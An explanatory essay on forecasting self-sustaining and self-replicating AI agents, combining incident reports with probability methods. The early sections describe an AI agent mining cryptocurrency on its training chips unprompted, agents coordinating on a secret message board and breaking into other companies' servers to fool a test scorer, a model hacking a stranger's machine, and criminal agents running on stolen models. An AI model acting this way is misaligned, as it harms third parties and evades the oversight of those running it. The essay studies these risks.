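Criminals have a better reason than hobbyists to want an agent that finds its own computing power. If it runs on somebody else's model, the victim pays for it. The operators also stay anonymous and avoid account bans by model providers, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking.

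In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported the closest known approach to a self-sustaining criminal agent. It had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. That summer, attackers sent the decoy their agent's complete instructions, apparently believing a real model would carry them out.

The instructions told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and login details, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and it had tools for finding more exposed models and leaked access keys. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's conclusion that the agent seemed designed to sustain itself, with "each compromise capable of funding the next".

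Symantec did not see any of this happen. The decoy recorded the instructions but did not run the attackers' tools, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) points out. A second request a day later contained a script for installing a mining program, which the decoy did not run either. Symantec also logged more than 127,000 outside requests to the decoy, but they came from tens of thousands of addresses, and most were routine probes or attempts to use stolen keys. The total therefore does not show how active this agent was. According to TechRadar, Symantec did not say how many victims the agent had compromised.

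So there is good evidence that somebody built such an agent and tried to run it on a stolen model. The attackers probably also contacted machines other than the decoy. But there is no direct evidence that one compromise ever led to the next.

If the design worked, the stolen models would keep the agent running, so it could count as self-sustaining even though its operators would presumably keep the mined coins. It would not count if the operators had to keep restarting it. At ten seconds a step, 100,000 steps would take about 12 days, and somebody might then have to start it again.

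Criminals can also sell stolen access to AI accounts. World Journal's *Google威脅情報小組警示：LLM劫持正興起*, a Chinese-language report, describes research by Google and its security company Mandiant into a growing division of labour, in which some groups break into companies' AI accounts and others pool the stolen access and resell it. A thief can therefore make money from an account straight away, and has a reason to run an agent on it only if the agent would earn more than a buyer would pay.

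Heavy use can also expose the theft. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says a victim may notice a spike if an attacker uses two billion tokens a day, but might miss lighter use. An agent that ran on stolen accounts would have to work slowly or keep finding new ones.

Sysdig has found two other signs that criminals are handing more work to AI. Attackers used an exposed model to power an automated attack tool, although they were still testing it and Sysdig did not see them use it on anyone else. Sysdig also documented JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation in which an AI agent took 31 seconds to diagnose a failed login, fix the problem and get in. Shane Barney, a security executive quoted in Security Magazine, says it did this without human help. These cases are good evidence that criminals will let agents work unsupervised,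 but that is a smaller step than letting them support themselves.

A criminal has little reason to give up the proceeds, so criminals would most likely build an agent that covers its own running costs and sends the profits to an owner. That agent could end up without an owner if its operators were arrested or moved on to something else. If it could find its own next model, it might keep running without one, as the Conficker worm did, so arrests alone would not reliably stop it.

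### Acting without instructions

An agent could also begin to acquire resources while doing an ordinary task. ROME, an experimental model from researchers linked to Alibaba, is the clearest example of an agent turning computing power towards making money. *Let It Flow* (2025), which introduced the model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers where ROME was in training. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred over several runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code.

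The logs showed that ROME itself had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the chips assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks did not require them.

It is unclear why ROME mined cryptocurrency. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which could mean a step towards some goal or just a by-product, and they do not identify a goal that the mining served. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that ROME's training data may have included examples of automated mining. If so, the model could have been repeating a familiar pattern, with no plan for the money.

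The paper's account of the incident mentions no earnings. The mining used chips the company was already paying for, so ROME raised the company's costs without becoming less dependent on it. The researchers then tightened ROME's restrictions and changed its training.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more evidence of their reasons. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their secret message board. The agents found a way to produce the expected answers early on, but thought an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Their search for a way to fool the scorer led them to Hugging Face. The scorer made no such check, so the effort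 did not improve their results.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Two of the investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time:

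| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail. The third row is the closest to gathering resources for their own sake, but even in those cases the agents mostly seem to have wanted access because it might help them, or the group, with the test.

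The agents did not put their own survival first either. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs, since the results might help the others, although one of them tried to delay. An agent with a shrinking budget passed its notes to a newcomer that had more budget left. The group's projects could therefore outlast individual agents, but only because OpenAI had launched so many agents.

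The agents did take computing power. Willison (2026), a programmer, quotes the technology chief of the cloud company Modal as saying that a Modal customer had left open a service that let anyone on the internet run code. The agents used it, and later ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. The model behind the agents stayed at OpenAI and did not run on any of these machines. Early on July 12 many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them, and activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. The agents had no income, so they could not have replaced the computing power OpenAI was supplying.

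The scaffold and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT can cut the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, the roughly 700 in July would have been about seven. The drop could be even larger, because agents recruited one another. As the attack sped up, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in. But a handful might still be enough to start the process.

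The hundredfold reduction applies only to agents that run with those settings, so it doesn't cover someone who runs a published model with a homemade scaffold. Companies can also fail to use protections they already have. OpenAI was not running its monitors for models' written reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

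Other cases have since come to light. Big Technology lists incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including one in which OpenAI's agents got into files on Australia's public health insurance system. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a stranger's machine during a hacking exercise in January. The model had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it continued until its token budget ran out.

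None of the agents on Big Technology's list supported itself. METR studied four AI companies in early 2026 and judged that small rogue deployments were plausible, but it found no clear case of agents amassing resources for their own ends. ROME might be an exception, but nobody knows what its mining was for. Companies can also miss cases. Anthropic overlooked the January incident when it first searched 141,000 records because it had relied on an AI agent to search them.

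The evidence is therefore much stronger for agents that break rules to finish a task than for agents that set out to support themselves. But companies run so many agents that some could still try to support themselves, even if the inclination is rare. If one run in ten million led an agent to try to fund itself, a billion runs would produce about 100 attempts. Most would begin on machines a company controls, where ending the run would also end the attempt unless the agent had already found another model to use.

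### What each case lacked

The levels in this table are those of Qu and colleagues' ladder.

| Case | What it obtained | Level on present evidence | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs' agents | No revenue | 1 | An income |
| Vechen's agent | About $5, according to its developer | 1 | Enough income to cover its costs |
| Automaton | No confirmed results | Unknown | Evidence that it can pay its way |
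| Agent that Symantec caught | No confirmed victims | 1 | Evidence that it moved from one stolen model to another without its operators |
| ROME | Chips that its developer already paid for | 1 | Income or computing power from outside the company |
| Hugging Face agents | The ability to run code on other companies' servers | 1 | Money, and a model to use outside OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Control of a stranger's machine | 1 | A way to continue after its budget ran out |

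The criminal agent may be closer to the definition than its level on the ladder suggests. The second level requires control of funds, but an agent could run on stolen models without controlling any. Symantec's evidence doesn't show whether this agent ever ran that way.

The Hugging Face agents meet about half of METR's 2023 definition. They obtained computing power and switched strategies when one failed, but they did not make money or install their own weights on new machines. Agents may not lack the second ability for long, because OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones with published weights, to reach comparable abilities soon.

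## Combining the parts into a probability

For a self-sustaining agent to exist, a model and scaffold must be capable of the work, somebody must launch the agent (or it must start by itself), it must obtain enough money or computing power to cover its costs, and it must survive attempts to stop it. If a forecaster gives each of these four conditions a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%.

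The conditions probably aren't independent, because a better model would help an agent do the work, earn money and avoid removal. Suppose the forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be easy for agents, with a 95% chance for each condition, or hard, with a 45% chance for each. Each condition still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance of all four is 81% in the easy world and 4% in the hard one, which averages to 43%.

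The figure is higher because each condition that holds is evidence that the world is easy. The first has a 70% chance. If it holds, the second has a 79% chance, then the third 86% and the fourth 90%, and multiplying these gives 43%. A forecaster should therefore ask how likely each condition is *if the earlier ones have already happened*:

chance of all four = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) × P(D if A, B and C)

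Dependence between the conditions can also lower the combined probability. Better models push down the price of an agent's work, and a capable agent that frightened people could prompt stricter identity checks. If each of the four conditions has a 70% chance of being met, the chance that all four are met could be anywhere from zero to 70%. It can't exceed 70%, because meeting all four can't be more likely than meeting any one of them. It could be zero, because the four 30% chances of failure add up to 120%, so the failures could be spread such that at least one condition fails in every case.

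### Detailed stories and long chains

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer claim that the story would make true, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, tells a detailed story of this kind in Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). In it, an agent contacts a cloud company, finds a way to run on the company's machines, and then spreads by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin.

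Aguirre offers this scenario as an illustration, without a probability. It is easy to picture, but it can't be more likely than the broader claim that some agent ends up running outside its developer's control. If that claim had a 20% chance, and half of such cases began at a cloud company and half of those then spread, the full scenario would have a 5% chance.

The opposite error is to divide an event into so many stages that the product becomes tiny. Suppose a forecaster gives an agent a 70% chance of earning enough, then splits this into finding customers, winning their business, doing the work, getting paid and keeping the account open. Five stages at 80% each give only 33%. Each stage would need about 93% to match the original 70%. People tend to avoid figures that high, and they forget that an agent that has won customers and done the work is more likely than average to get paid. Comparing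 the product with a direct estimate of the whole exposes the discrepancy, although the direct estimate could be the wrong one.

Long chains also describe only one way for something to happen. A forecaster in 2025 might have considered whether agents would escape a test environment, find one another, cooperate, obtain outside computing power, break into another company and keep going after it locked them out. Giving each of these six stages a 30% chance and multiplying them produces 0.07%, yet OpenAI's agents did all of this in July 2026. The low figure might have been fair for that exact sequence, but it would have been a bad estimate of the chance of any serious incident, because one could have happened in many other ways.

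### One agent that pays its way by the end of 2028

The single-agent question is whether, by the end of 2028, an agent that starts with at most $100 will cover its costs for 90 days from sales to willing customers, with an audit to prove it. Each input in this table is illustrative and applies only if the stages above it have happened.

| Stage | Low (illustrative) | Middle (illustrative) | High (illustrative) |
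|---|---|---|---|
| An agent can run a small business for 90 days without unpaid repairs | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Somebody launches one under the question's rules | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| At least one finds enough paying customers | 20% | 45% | 75% |
| At least one of those keeps its accounts, wallet and server | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| A successful agent passes an audit in time | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All five | 2% | 13% | 44% |

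Launching gets the highest figures because people are already trying. Income has the widest range because the evidence conflicts. Success on freelance projects rose about sixfold in nine months, but the seven agents that Bottleneck Labs put in charge of businesses earned nothing in three days. The starting limit of $100 would also last only about four days at a dollar an hour, so the agent would have to make its first sales almost immediately or spend most of its time switched off.

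The low and high columns assume that the middle estimates are all wrong in the same direction. If each input is equally likely to be low, middle or high, independently of the others, the average probability is still 13%. If all five inputs are low, middle or high together, the average is 20%. A reasonable summary of these inputs would be 13–20%, with an outer range of 2–44%.

Without the audit, the middle estimate is 26%. That is higher than the 7–15% from past cases, even though those figures covered every kind of self-sustaining agent and this question covers only honest trade. Lowering the chance of finding enough customers from 45% to 21% would reduce the estimate to 12%. Different views on whether strangers will buy enough from an unattended agent could therefore explain most of the disagreement.

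The historical figure is probably too low because it is partly based on decades when no program could have done the work. But the 45% is a guess, and no published result has shown an agent meeting the condition. Averaging 12% and 26% gives 19% before the audit and about 10% after it.

### Adding other routes

An agent could also support itself on stolen computing power, or on gifts and token sales. Give each of these routes an illustrative 15% chance by the end of 2028, alongside 26% for honest sales. Adding the three gives 56%, which is too high because it counts cases where more than one route succeeds more than once. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

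1 − (1 − 0.26) × (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.15) = 47%

If the other two routes work only when honest sales work too, the probability that at least one route works stays at 26%. Positive correlation makes it more likely that all the conditions hold, but less likely that at least one route works.

The broader existence claim would then have a chance of 26–47%, but the two added routes rest on even less evidence than the first.

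### A population that lasts a year by the end of 2030

The answer to the population question is yes if at least 50 devices are running copies when a public removal attempt begins, and at least 50 are running descendants of those copies a year later without human help. The attempt has to begin by the end of 2029. This table gives illustrative low, middle and high inputs, in that order.

| Stage | Weight replicator (illustrative) | Scaffold replicator (illustrative) |
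|---|---|---|
| An agent can spread outside a laboratory | 60%, 80%, 95% | 80%, 90%, 97% |
| Somebody releases one, or one starts by itself | 70%, 85%, 95% | 80%, 90%, 97% |
| It reaches 50 devices and a removal attempt begins in time | 20%, 40%, 70% | 20%, 40%, 70% |
| At least 50 devices run its descendants a year later | 10%, 27%, 45% | 2%, 8%, 25% |
| Two security organisations trace the copies | 50%, 70%, 90% | 50%, 70%, 90% |
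| All five | 0.4%, 5%, 26% | 0.1%, 2%, 15% |

The middle figures for lasting a year, 27% and 8%, come from the earlier estimates of removal. Combining the two kinds of replicator gives a middle estimate of 5–7%, depending on how much their successes overlap. The low estimate is about 0.5% and the high estimate is 26–37%.

Survival lowers the estimate more than any other stage. Even if every other stage were certain, the middle estimate for a weight replicator would be only 27%. Better demonstrations of copying would raise the first row, but that row is already high, so the estimate would change very little.

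The table assumes that only one population of each kind reaches 50 devices. If three populations of weight replicators did, and each had an independent 27% chance of lasting, there would be a 61% chance that at least one lasted. The middle estimate for weight replicators would then rise from 5% to 12%. The true increase would probably be smaller, because defenders would learn from the first population how to remove the next two.

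One reader of eggsyntax's essay on scaffold replicators argued that once conditions could support a few such agents, copies would exploit every available opportunity almost at once, because copying takes few resources and an agent can redesign each copy to suit a new situation. If that is right, the estimate in the third row should be much higher for scaffold replicators. The fourth row would change less, because a population that grows quickly while renting the same few models can also disappear quickly.

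### Sorting the published forecasts

Most published forecasts about self-replication cover only one of these stages, usually capability.

In 2024, Amodei was asked when models would reach the more dangerous levels on Anthropic's safety scale. He answered that they might be able to replicate and survive in the wild between 2025 and 2028. Futurism reports that he added "I could be wrong" and gave no probability. A model could have this ability without anyone releasing it.

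A later warning has a much shorter deadline. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6–12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet. The essay appeared in September 2026, so the deadline falls between March and September 2027. Amodei too is describing an ability and gives no probability. He was also arguing that companies should slow down, so if they do and no such swarm appears, that won't refute the warning.

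A swarm that could hold the entire internet could also replicate and survive, so anyone who gives the 2026 warning a 30% chance of coming true by September 2027 has to give the 2024 forecast at least a 30% chance by the same date.

Some criticism of the warning mainly concerns the stage at which an agent starts by itself. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Boston 25 News that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security of the test environments was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called the Hugging Face attack negligence. Both points are good reasons to lower the chance of such a start at a careful company, but they have little bearing on what a more capable swarm could do once loose.

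Anthropic's October projection is the most specific and has the earliest date. Zhou and Freeman expect that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance in the replication tests by the end of 2026. They think that small weight replicators "may be possible soon after". GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, about 25 times as many as the largest models they count as small. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* adds that the smaller models had a way to ask a larger one for help but couldn't make good use of it.

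The Hindustan Times headline *Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end* makes the projection bolder by leaving out the condition about the historical rate. Even if small models pass the test on time, that settles only the first row of the population table. It settles that row only partly, because the researchers had left the target devices without a login.

Anthropic also made a prediction about how common agents will be. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes the company as expecting "a future awash with agents", including some outside human control, and as acknowledging that this goes beyond its experiments. The prediction has no date, so it can't be proven false. Anthropic is unsure which route such agents would take. According to Cybernews, Anthropic's researchers consider slow networks of insecure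 devices, fast attacks on data centres, and agents that get computing credits through scams. Having several possible routes makes the prediction more plausible than having only one, but it doesn't show that the agents would be numerous.

Two people gave probabilities in the discussion of eggsyntax's essay in March 2026. The reader who expected copies to spread quickly put even odds on seeing scaffold replicators by the end of the year. eggsyntax gave less than a 20% chance that they would cause serious harm in 2026, not counting scams started by people. The two estimates are compatible because replicators could appear without causing serious harm.

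As of December 5, 2026, with 26 days left in the year, nobody has confirmed a scaffold replicator running outside human control. If the reader had spread the 50% evenly over the period from mid-March, the chance of a first case in the remaining days would be about 6%. But the reader never said what would count. A loose definition might include an agent that starts copies of itself as part of its owner's experiment, and a hidden replicator would meet any definition without anybody knowing.

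Another participant in that discussion expected published models to match the leading models of the time within six to nine months, making deliberate misuse much easier. The gap AISI has measured suggests that this timing was roughly right for hacking. One condition can therefore be met on schedule without the event it was supposed to enable taking place. A third participant had thought agents might spiral out of control within weeks or months, but had already withdrawn that forecast because the agents weren't autonomous enough.

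| Forecast | What it predicts | Probability given | Date or period | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2024 | A model capable of self-replication | None, only an estimated date | May 2026 | Date passed |
| Amodei, 2024 | Models able to replicate and survive | None | 2025–2028 | Two years left |
| eggsyntax's reader, March 2026 | Scaffold replicators exist | 50% | End of 2026 | 26 days left |
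| eggsyntax, March 2026 | They cause serious harm | Below 20% | End of 2026 | 26 days left |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm able to take over the internet | None | March–September 2027 | Period begins in three months |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Small models match GLM-5.2 in replication tests | None | End of 2026 | 26 days left |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Many agents, some outside human control | None | None | Can't expire |

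The Metaculus estimate came from only three forecasters, so if it turns out to be wrong, that would be little evidence about forecasters in general. Among longer-running questions, the one on self-replication before 2030, which is on both Manifold and Metaculus, is closest to the prevalence claim. Its probability should be higher than the 5–7% above because it doesn't require the copies to survive a year of removal efforts, although its earlier deadline lowers the probability.

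### The debate over self-sufficient AI

The widest numerical disagreement is between Cotra and Lee, over the much harder condition of self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee gives it a less than 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

They disagree less about software than you would expect from these figures. Cotra recalls a post in which Lee said it would not be surprising if AI had the necessary intelligence within a decade but lacked enough bodies to use it. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about robots and whether machines can acquire the knowledge of how to run an industry.

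Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but so far they aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the AI controlling them limits them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. A human body also works for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week has to go back to the factory.

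After a robot matches a person in the laboratory, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million to one billion cheap, repairable robots needed to replace people. Cotra thinks millions might be enough for an AI civilisation of reasonable size, and asks whether, once everyone agrees the robots are good enough, forecasters should extrapolate their production as they do for solar panels.

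The date depends heavily on how many robots are needed. Suppose factories make 10,000 good robots in the first year, double production every year and never lose a robot. They would make five million by the end of the ninth year but wouldn't reach 100 million until the fourteenth. If production tripled every year, they would reach 100 million within ten years. Cotra's forecast is therefore compatible with fast but not absurd growth, provided that good robots arrive almost immediately and last. Lee accepts that manufacturing is fairly predictable once it starts, but objects that nobody can predict when robots will become durable enough for the count to begin.

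Lee also doubts that companies will want humanoids for most jobs, because a simpler machine bolted to the floor can do 90% of a task more cheaply while a person carries the parts over. Robots could then do almost everything while people remained essential for the last few per cent. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over that remaining work, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and history at around the same time from very broad training.

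Lee and Cotra rely on different precedents. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago. It proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%, although people thought they could extrapolate. Cotra replies that software was the main obstacle for self-driving cars as well, which makes recent progress in AI more relevant. The record of AI forecasts partly supports both of them, because progress was faster than expected in mathematics but slower in folding laundry.

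Lee's other main argument is about tacit knowledge, skills that people have but haven't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Lee isn't sure it would be profitable, because replacing workers saves only their wages if they aren't what limits a factory's output. Cotra and the moderator, Clara Collier, respond that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and Collier adds that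 American factories struggle to find trained staff. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but thinks the hard part may be transferring the expertise. The shortages of chips and trained staff are good evidence against the claim that nobody would pay for automation, but they don't show whether the automation would work.

Cotra's forecast includes a second route that doesn't require millions of humanoids. Very intelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but points out that engineers can build airplanes and still can't build a bird that lands on a branch. Self-healing bodies might need a kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Little direct evidence supports this route, so a forecaster should estimate its probability separately and check how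 much of the 50% depends on it.

Lee argues that hands, durability, cost, numbers and know-how all have to work out, but one rapid advance in AI could improve several of them together, so Lee's estimate of less than 10% within 20 years looks too low. Cotra's estimate of 10 years leaves almost no time for the delays that have slowed nearly every machine that works among people. Giving the two views equal weight would put the chance within 10 years at a little over 25%.

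Cotra and Lee would also interpret some evidence differently. If factories filled up with specialised robots but few companies bought humanoids, Cotra would see automation taking over more of the work that AI depends on, while Lee would take it as a sign that people were still doing the part that machines couldn't.

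## Updating on signals and deciding when to act

Cotra and Lee both named signals that would change their forecasts of self-sufficient AI, such as the cost and repairability of humanoid robots. Anyone forecasting self-sustaining agents needs a similar list and a way to decide how much each signal should change their estimate.

### Updating by odds

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 20% chance of being true. The odds are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, or 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is three, the odds become 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, which here is 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

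Multiplying the probability by three, instead of the odds, would turn an estimate of 20% into 60%, which is too high, and 40% into 120%, which is impossible. Evidence that triples the odds would raise an estimate of 1% to only 3%, so an unlikely claim can remain unlikely even after a fairly strong signal.

### A year without reports

The absence of reports is also evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a self-sustaining agent is already running somewhere. Suppose also that if one exists, there is a 60% chance that somebody will detect and report it within a year, and if none exists, there is a 5% chance of a false report in that time. A year without reports then has a 40% chance if the agent exists and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by the ratio of these chances, 0.42, gives odds of 0.105, so the probability falls from 20% to about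 10%.

The inference gets weaker as detection gets worse. The table keeps the starting estimate of 20% and the 5% chance of a false report.

| Chance of detecting a real agent within a year | Estimate after a year of silence | Estimate after a report |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 82% |
| 60% | 10% | 75% |
| 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row a report is as likely without an agent as with one, so neither silence nor a report carries any information.

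Nobody knows the true detection rate, but one case suggests that 60% is generous. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the search in which Anthropic missed Claude Opus 4.6's January break-in found three other incidents. The search therefore caught at most three out of four, even though Anthropic was searching its own records. An agent that rents servers under a false name would leave traces at several companies, and no single company would see them all.

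A second year without a detection would lower the estimate from 10% to 4% if the chances of detection in the two years were independent. They probably aren't, because an agent that hid well enough to escape notice in the first year would probably escape it in the second.

Silence also affects a forecast less than it affects an estimate of what exists now. If there is a separate 15% chance that an agent will start by the end of 2028, the year of silence lowers the forecast for that date from 32% to about 23%.

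### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives each AI agent six attempts at the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long people took. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

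A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

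Extrapolating the time horizon to 2028 is risky. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives a doubling time of about seven months over six years, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Over two years, those rates imply 11-fold and 64-fold increases. Equal multiples may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

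The longest readings are the least reliable. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. By May it was warning that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, progress continued on work that a computer can check, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

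Evidence from real work is less favourable to agents than the benchmark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the 80% time horizon, which had reached four hours by early 2026, with data from inside AI companies. At the same success rate, agents could handle real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

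Agents are still getting better at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Results by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Writing that software is the closest to what a weight replicator has to do, although installing existing software is much easier.

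The real-work figures deserve more weight than METR's benchmark in a forecast about self-sustaining agents, because nobody will prepare tidy tasks for an agent that has to find its own customers. But those figures may understate such an agent's chances, because it doesn't need to do research at a leading AI company to earn a dollar an hour.

### How far open-weight models lag

A weight replicator can copy only weights it can get, so its abilities depend on the best open-weight models, meaning those whose weights are published. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag keeps growing until a better open model appears. Forecasters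 should therefore compare lags measured at the same point, such as the day of release. At release, the lags of five major models since 2024 ranged from 64 to 175 days, with no steady decline.

The lag may be longer in the skills that matter most for replication. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap for hacking and related abilities. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which promotes open models and has described its report as partly advocacy.

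Hardware can matter more than the lag. Mozilla's listed setup for running Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family, needs at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading closed model on a general index, a much bigger gap than the four-month figure suggests. When forecasting weight replicators that have to steal or rent their machines, it is more useful to track the best model that runs on one chip.

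### A table of signals

Each row in the table lists a possible event and the latest related reading. The effects are illustrative likelihood ratios that apply only to the odds of the part of the forecast named in the last column.

| What to watch for | Latest reading | Source | Effect on the odds | Part it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor confirms a month of unaided profit | Seven agents earned nothing in 72 hours | Bottleneck Labs | Raises, × 4 | Finding enough customers |
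| METR's 80% time horizon doubles | About 4 hours in early 2026 | Naam | Raises, × 1.2 | Running a business unattended |
| The open-weight lag in hacking falls below two months | 6–7 months | Barry | Raises, × 1.5 | Weight replicators' ability to spread |
| An agent replicates on a defended network with no planted weakness | 81% success against a target with one simple weakness and no defences | Air and colleagues | Raises, × 3 | Reaching 50 devices |
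| Copies of an agent outlast a removal attempt by a month | About 70% of botnet servers lasted five days or less | Tanabe and colleagues | Raises, × 3 | Lasting a year |
| Two security organisations confirm an agent without an owner | No agent on a list of recent incidents supported itself | Big Technology | Raises, × 20 | Whether one exists |
| Cloud and payment companies verify the identity behind every account | Many platforms check identity, but some services sell models and servers for cryptocurrency | Qu and colleagues | Lowers, × 0.5 | Keeping accounts, wallet and server |
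| Next year's models still fall short of an employee's standard | None of six models met it | Hong | Lowers, × 0.5 | Finding enough customers |
| Success on real research tasks stops rising | 46% on tasks of two to four hours | OpenAI | Lowers, × 0.6 | Running a business unattended |

A signal's position in the chain can matter as much as its strength. The middle estimate of the chance that one agent pays its way by the end of 2028, including the audit, was 13%. Part of that estimate was a 45% chance that an agent finds enough customers. A month of audited profit would raise that chance to 77% and the whole estimate to 22%. A doubling of the time horizon would raise the chance that an agent can run a business from 85% to 87%, and the whole estimate would still round to 13%. Time horizons get far more publicity than audits, but they mostly concern a stage that already has a high probability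 in the estimate.

### Counting evidence once and keeping the threshold fixed

Several of these signals partly measure the same trend, as the replication experiments did. Mozilla calculated its 4.4-month lag from METR's time horizons, so a forecaster who updates on both counts some of the same data twice. One remedy is to sort the signals into groups, such as general ability, income and removal, and update once for each group. A second signal in the same group should count only for the information it adds to the first.

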